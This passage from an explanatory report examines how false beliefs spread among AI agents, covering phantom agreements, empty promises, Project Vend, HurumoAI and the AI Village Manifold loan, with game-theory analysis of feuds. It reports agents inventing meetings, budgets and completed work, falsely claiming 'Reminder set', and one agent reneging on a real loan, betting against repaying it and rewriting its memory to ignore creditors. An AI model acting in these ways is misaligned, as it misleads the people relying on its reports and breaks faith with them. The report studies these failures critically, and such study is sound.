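Copies of one model share leanings. Wan and colleagues asked each model for its own yes-or-no verdict and compared it with the majority view of a group of its copies. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, even though the agents in the group had started with different facts and opinions. Such a group may therefore agree partly because the model was already inclined to give that answer.

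The evidence that combining models from different companies helps is mixed. In Wan's experiment, a group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts from the news stories, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%. But Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 were already better at keeping facts, with 65% and 72% in single-model groups, compared with 32% for GPT-4.1. Those three figures average 56%, close to the mixed group's 60%, so mixing itself may have added very little.

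Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams in which every agent used the stronger model. Teams that worked by discussion did 2 points better, which the paper attributes largely to the stronger model. Neither study measured how often two models make the same mistake on the same question, which is needed to work out how much a second opinion helps.

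For private events, a different source is probably more valuable than a different model. If models from three companies read the same misleading note, they may all draw the same reasonable conclusion. An agent that shares the first agent's model but has seen the original email is much better placed to object.

### Checking and stored copies

Some agents in groups seem to leave checks to others. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked its subordinate what it had done, whereas the other models generally gave orders without following up. But agents working alone also skip checks, as Haiku did when it looked at its stock only once. Kim's results suggest that groups do better when checking is part of some agent's job. None of these studies compared how often the same agent checks a claim when it works alone and when colleagues could check instead, so they can't show whether working in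 a group makes agents careless.

A large group does not necessarily include an agent that corrects a mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in contact with one another in July 2026, and that much of their joint work was based on a false belief about how they were scored.

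The number of stored copies also matters, since extra false entries made purely false answers more common in the experiment on shared memory. But a lone agent can accumulate copies too. Sonnet repeatedly wrote that its vending business was dead, and each message became part of the history it read next. Groups also have an advantage, because one agent's memory file may preserve a fact that the others have lost, but they benefit only if somebody compares the files.

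### When groups amplify errors and when they correct them

Groups are not generally worse than single agents. They tend to correct a false claim when at least one agent has an independent reason to doubt it and shares that reason. The reason can come from training, as with photosynthesis, or from a separate document, as with company filings. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that sharing is often the harder part, since agents that together had all the necessary facts still failed until a rule made them share.

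The danger is greatest when a claim has a single source, concerns a private event, and reaches the other agents only through one another's messages. Adding agents then adds repetition but no more evidence, and each agent may count the repetition as support. If agents pick up the claim faster than they drop it, it keeps circulating. Discussion can make this worse by removing the details that would have raised doubts. The contact list met all of these conditions. The Heifer claim met most of them, but in that case the group had a refusal that could have stopped the claim.

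This conclusion about private events is partly an inference, because the existing comparisons use public facts, give the single agent more information, or use falsehoods that the researchers planted. A direct test would give a single agent and a group equal budgets and the same incomplete notes about a private event, then count the false beliefs that remained after several sessions.

The consequences could differ even if a group and a single agent started with the same number of false beliefs. Haiku sent its threats to one supplier from one email account, whereas several agents in the Village each had an account and could send their own versions of the Heifer claim to different charities.

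## Agreements, resources and deadlines that never existed

A phantom agreement is one that at least one agent acts on although the parties never made it. An agent that believes in an agreement usually gives something up for it. It may stop looking for other partners, spend money or turn down a safer plan, and if the agreement is a phantom, it may get nothing in return. Invented budgets and deadlines cause similar losses, sometimes as part of the same imagined deal.

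### The four parts of an agreement

An agreement has an offer, an acceptance, terms such as who does what and by when, and a record kept by at least one party. Agents can make up any of these parts, even when the rest are real.

In the budget example, Alder did suggest a meeting, but nobody accepted. In its note, Alder recorded the meeting as agreed and changed "maybe Tuesday" to a fixed appointment.

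An agent can also accept its own offer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a negotiation in which an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B made a counter-proposal and wrote ACCEPT in the same message, before its partner could reply. The researchers found this while rereading three negotiations that their software had counted as failures. In the other two, the agents had reached a deal, but the software didn't record it because they hadn't written ACCEPT in the required form.

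Even a clear acceptance may not produce a deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes two Claude Sonnet 5 agents bargaining over an item that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. One agent wrote "Deal, I accept $55." A safeguard blocked the trade and both agents got nothing, but anyone who read only that message would have thought the agents had a deal.

Some environments make it harder for agents to act on an agreement or event that never existed. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where certain actions require another agent's prior consent, and an agent can accept an invitation only if the event is in the system. The software blocks actions that don't meet these conditions, whatever the agent claims, while a group chat has no such check.

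A false belief about a deal can take three forms:

- One side believes in a deal that was never made. Alder was in this position when it waited for Birch.
- Both sides believe in it, as Alder and Birch did once Birch had apologised.
- Both sides remember a real deal, but with different terms. At least one of them is then acting on terms that nobody agreed to.

### What a phantom agreement costs

Suppose Alder and Birch each have a safe task worth 3 points. They can give it up to join a project that earns them 5 points each, but only if both take part and the project has the budget it needs. If the project fails, an agent that joined it gets nothing.

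| Situation | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither believes in a deal | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only Alder believes in a deal | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both believe in it, and the budget exists | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both believe in it, but the budget doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the agents benefit from an agreement they never made. The project needed both of them to turn up, and they did because they both believed in the agreement. But when the budget is imaginary, their belief can't supply it, and the outcome is worse if both agents believe in the agreement than if only one does, because then neither keeps its safe task.

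An unsure agent should join only if the project's chance of success is above 60%, since 5 × 0.6 = 3. Say Alder thinks there is an 80% chance that Birch will turn up and, independently, a 70% chance that the budget exists. The chance of success is then 56%, and joining is worth 2.8 points on average, so Alder should keep its task. If "we probably have the budget" becomes "we have the budget" in its notes, the chance of success appears to be 80% and joining appears to be worth 4 points, so Alder would join.

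### Real deals with different terms

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a game in which agents often lost track of real deals. Two agents shared a limited stock of resources, such as stone and wood, which each needed for private projects. Each sent up to five messages and then submitted its purchases without seeing the other's. If together they asked for more of a resource than there was, both got nothing.

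Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 2,880 rounds and asked for too much in 15.7% of them. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found that agents had incompatible ideas of the situation in 21.4% of rounds and abandoned an agreement in 17.1%. Agents abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which both agents got nothing. These figures are rough, because the reviewing model agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

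Some misunderstandings came from a shared name. In one game, each agent had a private project labelled "project_c", but one project needed stone and the other needed gold and wood. Each agent insisted that its own version was right, and they never resolved the disagreement.

In another game, an agent proposed taking two stone and eight wood, leaving its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner accepted and ordered its share. Just before ordering, the proposer wrote in its private reasoning that its partner would take "around 5-8 stone as discussed", but it didn't mention the wood. It then ordered all ten wood to complete its best project twice. The agents had asked for twelve wood when there were only ten, and both got nothing. If the proposer had kept to the deal, each would have earned 9 points.

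Giving agents more information solved only one of these problems. When Yao and colleagues showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects in advance, the share of rounds with incompatible ideas fell from 37.5% to 1.0%. Abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, even though the agents now understood what their partners needed.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it can't remind anyone of anything tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use that term for a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They distinguish three reasons why a promise may be empty:

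- the agent has no means of doing what it promised, such as sending an email without an email tool;
- the agent won't be running at the promised time and has no way to schedule the action;
- the promise is about what someone else will do, and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

An empty promise can be detected as soon as the agent makes it, while an ordinary broken promise shows up only later. The study also counted two related failures, in which an agent has the right tool and promises to act but never uses it, or announces "Reminder set" when it has set nothing.

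Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested four small open models on these requests in five set-ups. One set-up had no tools, another had only basic ones such as a clock, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to hand cases to human staff. They first identified the promises in the responses without using information about the model's tools, then applied fixed rules to determine whether the model could keep them. The table gives the percentage of responses with any of these failures when each model was told only that it was a helpful assistant.

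| Model | No tools | No tools, but told its limits | With a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged all the responses, including its own, so its low failure rate should be read with some caution. Human reviewers found that it judged the small models too strictly, but even after a correction for this, at least 31.5% of the small models' responses without tools were failures.

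The small models' rates are high partly because every user in the test asked for something to happen later. Tang and colleagues estimate that real chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contain only about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies. Agents that work together probably ask one another for later action much more often than the users in those logs did.

Telling a model what it couldn't do helped when it had no tools, but made no difference overall when it had a scheduler. Firm instructions to use the right tool or refuse removed most failures without tools, but with a scheduler they made models refuse more requests that they could have fulfilled. A checker that had the model rewrite faulty replies worked better and caused fewer needless refusals. However, it couldn't make the model set the requested reminder, so the user got only an honest answer.

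### From an empty promise to a phantom agreement

Suppose Alder asks Birch for some figures, and Birch replies, "I'll send them on Thursday morning." Birch runs only when it receives a message and saves no note of the promise. Alder writes "Birch is sending the figures on Thursday" in its memory file and turns down Cedar's offer to work them out. On Thursday nobody writes to Birch, so it doesn't run. If Alder writes on Friday, Birch begins a new session and finds no record of the promise.

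Unlike the budget meeting, this deal began with a real offer and acceptance. But Birch could never have kept its side, and by Friday it existed only in Alder's notes. In the payoff example, Alder would get 0 and Birch would get 3.

Promises on someone else's behalf are even closer to a pure phantom agreement. If Birch says that Cedar will check the figures, Alder may count on a promise that Cedar never made or heard about. Such promises made up 27.3% of the small models' promises when the models acted as a utility company's support agent without tools, but 1.3% when they acted as a general assistant. Agents in a team often have roles like the support agent's, and they know colleagues whose help they can promise.

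Tang and colleagues tested promises to human users in single exchanges, so the rates they found may not apply to agents that write to one another. Village agents, for instance, have memory files and run every weekday, so they can keep some promises that a chatbot couldn't.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, for the "initial contract signing" with Andon Labs.

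Claudius did have a working relationship with Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop, but it made up the discussion and the signing. After the employee corrected it, Claudius told a more elaborate story that included a place and a formal ceremony.

The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't do that, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting in which security explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. That meeting never took place either, but Claudius passed on the false explanation and went back to normal. The invented meeting thus ended the problems that earlier invented events had caused.

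Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. Its account doesn't suggest that anyone prompted Claudius to invent Sarah, although the set-up misled Claudius in some ways, such as by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack. The staff didn't believe the stories, so this false belief wasn't shared.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer Claude models and reported to a manager agent. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organisers had to step in.

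Staff induced the first part of this mistake by deliberately trying to trick Claudius. But the vote was about what to call an agent, and Claudius itself seems to have turned it into the election of a person.

The manager agent, Seymour Cash, made strange claims without prompting from staff. It and Claudius sometimes chatted all night. In one message, Cash announced that in 12 hours and 47 minutes they had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" (a pipeline is a company's expected future sales). Claudius repeated the figures as "ultimate completion metrics" and confirmed the achievement. Both agents ran on the same model, so Claudius was poorly suited to check Cash's claims.

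The two agents clearly confirmed each other's claims without human encouragement, but the exchange is weaker evidence that they shared a false belief. Anthropic doesn't report that either agent ordered stock or set prices because of the infinite pipeline, and they may only have been congratulating each other with increasing excitement. Anthropic says firmer prompting eventually stopped the nightly rambling.

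### A company staffed by agents

In June 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which all his colleagues were AI agents. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he recalls one of them phoning to say that the company had done user testing with 200 users, when no testing had taken place. He also says in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that agents would call him unprompted to report work they had never done. By his rough estimate, 10% of what they told him was made up.

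Made-up details lasted because every agent had a memory document that recorded its conversations. Ratliff gave Kyle Law, the chief executive, only a basic role. When he asked about Kyle's past, Kyle made up a degree from Stanford and jobs at two start-ups. The document recorded these claims, and recorded them again each time Kyle repeated them. R&D World reports that Kyle also claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment. HurumoAI had raised no money, so an agent that relied on this claim could have tried to spend money the company didn't have.

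Outsiders could also plant false memories. If someone wrote to an agent about a trip they had supposedly taken together, the agent would agree that the trip had happened, make up details about where they had eaten, and record the person in its memory as a friend. A stranger could use this to invent a past deal and then ask the agent to honour it.

In a milder case, Ratliff joked about a company offsite, and the agents treated the idea as a decision. According to R&D World, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of computing credit before he stopped them. They kept going partly because each message triggered a reply from another agent and they had no instructions about when to stop.

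The agents also forgot real agreements. They would give a human intern a task and later not remember asking her to do it.

This is one journalist's account of an experiment he ran for a podcast, and his 10% figure is an impression. Ratliff warns that small changes to a prompt can greatly change how agents behave, and that outsiders can't judge an experiment such as Anthropic's without seeing the full prompt. The same applies to HurumoAI. An agent playing an entrepreneur will probably make up a past if asked about it, but role-play doesn't explain the report of 200 test users as easily.

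### Invented budgets, phones and deadlines

Besides the contact list, o3 made up a budget for the Village's *Resonance* event and started looking for a venue. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one by email before learning that it cost $7,500. The agents, who had no money, then switched to free venues.

o3 also believed it had a phone. When the agents needed to call a library, Claude Opus 4 realised that it couldn't, and Sonnet asked the organisers to make the call. o3 insisted that it would handle the calls itself. This was an empty commitment. According to AI Digest, the made-up budget, phone and contact list all made progress much harder for everyone, and the search would probably have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge. By day 20 the organisers had told the agents to give up and choose a park.

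Agents also invent resources in simulations. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that agents in Emergence World could converse plausibly while making false claims about what they owned. It recommends a ledger that checks whether a transaction is possible before recording it. Such a ledger would have stopped o3 from spending its imaginary budget, but o3 could still have told the other agents that the budget existed.

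There are fewer documented cases of invented deadlines. Gemini 3.5 Flash made up two planning dates for its festival client, and Claudius gave customers over-optimistic delivery times in the first phase of Project Vend. At HurumoAI, an agent called Megan would cut awkward phone calls short by falsely saying she had another meeting. A colleague who heard this might have planned around it.

A false deadline can make other false beliefs more harmful. If Alder thinks it must choose between its safe task and the joint project by noon, it may choose without waiting for Birch to confirm or checking that the budget exists. Unlike an imaginary contact list, which agents can keep looking for, a deadline eventually passes. If nothing has arrived by then, an agent could conclude that there was never a deadline, or that someone missed it.

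## How false beliefs become perceived betrayal and conflict

An agent that counts on a meeting or payment that never existed will eventually notice that nothing has happened. If it trusts its own notes, it may blame someone else. A misattributed betrayal is an accusation that another party broke faith, based on a false belief about what the parties agreed to or did.

The budget example could easily end in conflict. Alder expected Birch at a meeting that nobody had arranged, and Birch didn't come. Suppose Alder decides that Birch stayed away on purpose and writes "Birch ignores meetings it has agreed to" in its memory file. On Thursday Birch takes three hours to answer a question. Alder would normally ignore the delay, but now it sees another snub and adds a second line to the file. Cedar reads a warning from Alder and stops sending Birch its drafts.

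Birch did not do what Alder expected, so Alder made a judgement about Birch's motives and stored it as a fact. Alder then interpreted a harmless delay to fit that judgement, and Cedar accepted this interpretation without having seen any of the events.

Alder's suspicion should depend on how sure it is that there was an agreement. Suppose Alder remembers the "maybe" in its own message and puts the chance that Birch never agreed at 20%. If Birch did agree, there is a 90% chance that it turns up, an 8% chance that it forgets and a 2% chance that it stays away on purpose. When Birch doesn't turn up, Alder should put the chance that there was no agreement at 71%, that Birch forgot at 23%, and that Birch stayed away on purpose at 6%.

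If the "maybe" is missing from Alder's notes, Alder will be certain of the agreement. It will then infer from the same absence an 80% chance that Birch forgot and a 20% chance that Birch stayed away on purpose. That 20% is more than triple what Alder would have inferred with the "maybe" in place. The next time Alder shortens its notes, it may also cut "possibly" from "possibly on purpose".

A false belief can lead a single agent to perceive betrayal and start a conflict, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its vending-machine supplier. No other agent took up Haiku's accusation, but in the summer of 2026, several agents in the AI Village shared an accusation.

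### The Manifold loan

The Village's organisers had given each agent its own goal in July. Claude Opus 4.6 had to earn as much mana as it could on the prediction market Manifold. Claude Opus 4.5 had to gain subscribers for its newsletter, and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, had to improve the wellbeing of AI systems.

According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the agent started with 500 mana and accepted a 5,000 mana loan, which Opus 4.5 had arranged by relaying messages. On 5 August it wrote, "I absolutely intend to repay." The next morning, after discovering that it had bet on tennis titles Sinner never won, it noted that the loan was due in a day and that its money was tied up. It considered selling the Sinner bets at a loss. The outside observer floomf2653 takes this as a sign that the agent still meant to repay.

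Shortly before two that afternoon, Opus 4.5 asked three Manifold users to send money. Immediately afterwards, someone broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and transferred most of its mana out. The thief had found the account's access token, a password for software, in a file that anyone could read. Opus 4.5 told the users to hold off on sending money.

At 2:24 one of them asked Opus 4.5 to have Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and said the user could email it directly. This was sensible, since Opus 4.6 had just lost most of its money to a thief.

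The user then wrote to Opus 4.6 through Manifold's message system. GLM-5.2 had been watching Opus 4.6's page since the theft, and at 3:16 it posted a "security flag". It described the message as the same demand through a different channel and counted it as instance 58 of "Pattern 14", the agents' label for attempts to manipulate them. But less than an hour earlier, Opus 4.6 had invited the user to contact it directly. It had asked for an email rather than a Manifold message, but that difference hardly suggests bad faith.

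Eight minutes later GLM-5.2 had looked at two more messages, including one in which the lender used the word "scam". It announced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and asked the other agents to be careful about passing on requests. At 3:57 Opus 4.6 edited its memory file, changing an instruction to ignore all spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The new instruction applied to anyone who wanted the loan repaid.

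On the morning of 7 August, Opus 4.5 mistook messages it had written to one of the three users for the work of an impersonator. By then its memory contained the pressure campaign, and a message asking for payment looked like something an attacker would write. GLM-5.2 accepted the claim, and the agents' draft blog post listed the supposed impersonation as instance 66 of Pattern 14.

Just after noon, Opus 4.6 ruled out repaying the loan, even if another user gave it the full amount. It wrote that sending 5,150 mana would "gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". According to AI Digest, users had opened a market on whether it would repay, and Opus 4.6 bet that it would not.

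### What was real

The agents' story was partly true, which made it harder to dismiss.

| What the agents believed | What the recordings support |
|---|---|
| A thief took Opus 4.6's mana | True, but the thief returned it and had apparently meant to expose a weakness |
| Users were putting pressure on Opus 4.6 | True, and some of the pressure was hostile, but many messages simply asked it to keep its word |
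| Three parties were running a coordinated campaign | Unsupported, since most of the writers had money at stake and so had their own reasons to write |
| Someone impersonated Opus 4.5 | False, since Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself |
| Users donated mana to repair the damage | False, since they were paying to send requests for repayment |

The agents interpreted the same mana payments in two opposite ways. On 6 August, they counted the accompanying messages as part of the campaign against Opus 4.6. In the draft blog post, they described the payments as a spontaneous act of kindness. Each interpretation fit the story the agents were telling at the time, and neither included what the messages asked for.

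The 66 numbered instances were similarly weak evidence, since GLM-5.2 had counted at least some of them only because it assumed hostile intent. The impersonation then seemed to confirm the pattern, although Opus 4.5 had suspected an impersonator partly because it already believed in the campaign. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* describes an agent that was careful about small facts and often retracted its own errors, but rarely asked whether a large project was worth continuing. By early November, the agent had published 81,364 numbered "patterns" about AI wellbeing.

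The agents' goals probably made matters worse, as floomf2653 points out. GLM-5.2's job was to protect AI systems from distress, so it had a reason to look for mistreatment in the creditors' messages. Opus 4.6 was supposed to accumulate mana, which gave it a reason to welcome any argument against paying. Opus 4.5 needed material for its newsletter and published an admiring post about an AI that had said no.

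Gemini 2.5 Pro once mistook trouble with its computer's interface for a threat, and the other agents treated this as a false belief and tried to help it. floomf2653 thinks Opus 4.5 needed the same kind of help. Instead, the agent responsible for wellbeing believed Opus 4.5's claim of an attack.

Most of this comes from one observer, floomf2653, who had been following the Village for only a few days. The account links to the relevant moments in the recordings, so readers can check it. AI Digest's model-written summaries confirm the loan, the theft, the promise and the refusal. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the announcement about an impersonator among that agent's setbacks. But the summary for Opus 4.6 doesn't mention a pressure campaign, and the one for GLM-5.2 leaves out the loan, so the claim that GLM-5.2 shaped the outcome rests on floomf2653's reading of the recordings.

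### Whether the false belief caused the refusal

floomf2653 traces a direct line from the theft to GLM-5.2's warning, then to the edited memory file and the refusal. The timing fits. Opus 4.6 was looking for ways to raise money on the morning of 6 August, and a day later it wouldn't pay even with someone else's mana. In between, users offered it ways to profit from repaying, and none of them worked.

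Opus 4.6 gave a simpler explanation. Its goal was to have as much mana as possible, and repaying would have used up nearly all it had. When it reviewed the episode months later, it gave the same reason and admitted that it had bet against repayment "for profit". It might have made the same decision even if it had never heard of a pressure campaign.

The goal can't fully explain the refusal, because Opus 4.6 had the same goal when it promised to pay. Its finances had changed since then, but it could still repay. By the morning of 7 August its balance was above 5,800 mana, including 5,000 from a user who wanted it to settle the debt. Most plausibly, the goal gave Opus 4.6 a reason to refuse, and the supposed campaign gave it a reason to stop listening to objections. A single case can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

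The agents had wrongly accused their creditors of acting in bad faith. This agreement did exist, so Opus 4.6 gave the lender grounds for a legitimate complaint by refusing to pay. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions another Village agent interested in prediction markets that turned down a loan offer from a Manifold spectator.

### One false memory in a repeated game

Game theorists have long studied how a single mistake can start a feud. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

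When the same players meet many times, cooperation can benefit each of them, because each can punish the other later. One simple strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two players using it will cooperate indefinitely if neither makes a mistake.

Suppose Alder and Birch both play tit-for-tat, and after round 1 Alder wrongly records that Birch defected.

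| Round | Alder | Birch | Alder's points | Birch's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 2 Alder punishes Birch for something that didn't happen. Birch sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 3. Alder saw Birch cooperate in round 2, so it cooperates in round 3, but after Birch's retaliation it retaliates in round 4. They take turns retaliating from then on, even though Alder made only one error and everything it has recorded since is true. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

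### Errors that keep happening

Further errors can end the feud or make it worse. Suppose each player has a small, independent chance of misremembering the other's last move, and is as likely to mistake a defection for cooperation as the reverse. While the players are taking turns defecting, the next error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or make both defect. Once both are cooperating or both are defecting, the next error returns them to taking turns.

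In the long run, they spend half their time taking turns, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player's average is therefore

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The error rate doesn't appear in this calculation. If each player has a 1% chance of an error in each round, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and a lower rate only delays it. Without errors, each player would keep getting 3 points a round forever.

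The calculation assumes that agents imagine cooperation as well as defection, which may be too generous. If Alder and Birch sometimes imagine a defection but never imagine cooperation, an error while they are taking turns always leads to both defecting. No further error can get them out, so the long-run average falls to 1. Agents that have already decided someone is hostile may come close to this case. On 6 August, GLM-5.2's doubtful readings of the Manifold messages all suggested an attack.

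### Generosity and contrition

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared ways of coping with errors, including generosity, which means leaving some defections unpunished. If both players forgive 10% of the time, a false memory leads to an average of nine defections before one of them forgives. If they forgive a third of the time, the average is two.

Forgiving more than a third of defections would invite cheating. Against a player that forgives a share g of defections, a cheat that defects every other round averages (5 + 3g)/2 points per round. When g is above one third, this is more than the 3 points it would get by cooperating.

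The other remedy is contrition. A contrite player that has defected without cause accepts the other's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Say Alder means to cooperate but sends the wrong move. Birch retaliates once, Alder keeps cooperating, and after two bad rounds both are cooperating again. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity worked very well against players that made no allowance for errors, and that contrition did even better when the other players had adapted to errors.

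But their errors were slips in carrying out a move, and a player knows when it has made one. Alder's error is a false memory, which it doesn't recognize as an error. It thinks it defected because Birch had defected first, so it sees nothing to be sorry for. Birch knows its own defection was a response to Alder's. Neither is contrite, so they keep taking turns defecting, exactly as in the table. Contrition can help only after Alder finds out that its record is wrong, whereas generosity works without anyone knowing who started it.

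### Notes that last and spread

Tit-for-tat also has a short memory, which limits the damage. Alder acts on its false record once and then responds to what Birch really does. A false line in a memory file can keep causing damage because the agent reads it again in every session.

Suppose Alder's file contains the line "Birch can't be trusted" and Alder defects whenever it reads that line. Birch loses the first round 5 to 0 and then defects as well, so both get 1 point a round from then on. After 50 rounds, Alder has one false entry about Birch and dozens of true ones recording Birch's defections. If someone then deleted the false entry, the true ones would still seem to justify Alder's distrust.

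Birch can no longer end the feud by being generous either. If Birch forgives a third of Alder's defections, it lowers its own average to 0.67 points and raises Alder's to 2.33, which rewards Alder for continuing to believe the note. Only Alder can break the pattern, by trying cooperation despite the note.

Opus 4.6's new instruction to ignore the "loan campaign" worked in the same way, even though the loan wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, since the lender had already handed over the mana and could do little except complain. The instruction applied to every later message, including polite and profitable offers, and the refusals it encouraged brought more demands.

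Sharing a false memory also removes the protection of a majority vote. If five agents rarely misremember what Birch did and make their errors independently, a vote will almost always clear Birch. But if four of them have copied the fifth's false memory, all five will vote against Birch. The losses also grow, because each colleague that falls out with Birch turns a partnership worth 6 points a round into one worth 2. Once Birch defects against them in return, each can truthfully report that Birch defected.

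### The Memory Curse

These calculations assume players that follow fixed rules. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how language models' behavior changes with the number of previous rounds they can see, from none to 80. They had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, always with copies of the same model, and ran every setting three times.

The games all reward cheating in the short term:

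- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 200 points if they cooperate and 100 if they defect. A lone defector gets 300 and its partner gets nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5 and both receive the lower one. Whoever named it also gets a bonus of 2, and the other pays a penalty of 2. Naming 5 counts as cooperation.
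- In the trust game, two players get 10 points each if they trust each other and 4 each if they don't.

The agents knew there was a 99% chance of another round after each one, which makes cheating a poor choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 100 points immediately. But if its partner never cooperates again, the defector loses 100 points in every later round, and there are 99 later rounds on average.

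The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, in per cent, depending on how many past rounds they saw.

| Game and model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Public goods, Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 90 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 73 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
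| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26 | 98 | 89 | 35 | 8 |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 0 | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| Trust game, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 98 |

Most models cooperated little when they saw no history, because they couldn't reward or punish anyone. One or two rounds of history were usually enough for them to start cooperating. Beyond that, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were slight, such as Mistral 7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game. A model could do well in one game and badly in another, as Llama 3.3 did, and GPT-OSS-120B's larger size didn't protect it.

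GPT-OSS-20B's feuds were worse than tit-for-tat's. Two tit-for-tat players who took turns defecting would have averaged 150 points a round in this version of the prisoner's dilemma. With 80 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 114, close to the 100 that players get when both always defect.

The histories in these games were true, so the main results are about grudges over real defections and bear only indirectly on false beliefs. A false record of defection in an agent's notes would probably have a similar effect, but these games didn't test that. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

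Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' reasoning to see how it changed with longer histories. The agents wrote less about trust and future benefits, and in GPT-OSS-20B the share of such words fell by 57%. They didn't write much more about risk and betrayal, so they seem to have thought less about what they could gain together rather than become more suspicious.

To test this, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and also rose in the other three. This doesn't quite prove that the reasoning made the difference, because 98% of the training examples ended with a decision to cooperate. The model may simply have learned to cooperate, which was never risky because it played against copies of itself.

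Pairing agents with different history lengths gave clearer evidence of which one keeps a feud going. When one agent saw two past rounds and its partner saw 80, the partner cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout in the trust game. The agent with the short history kept offering to cooperate, rather like a generous player in the theory.

Liu and colleagues also report that asking the agents to reason before choosing often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately and 7% when it reasoned first. They suggest that listing a partner's past defections makes it easier for an agent to justify defecting. But in one public goods comparison, reasoning raised Gemma 3's contribution rate from 0% to 53%. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 contributed in 79% of cases when it saw three past rounds but in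 none when it saw two or five, which is hard to explain as an effect of memory.

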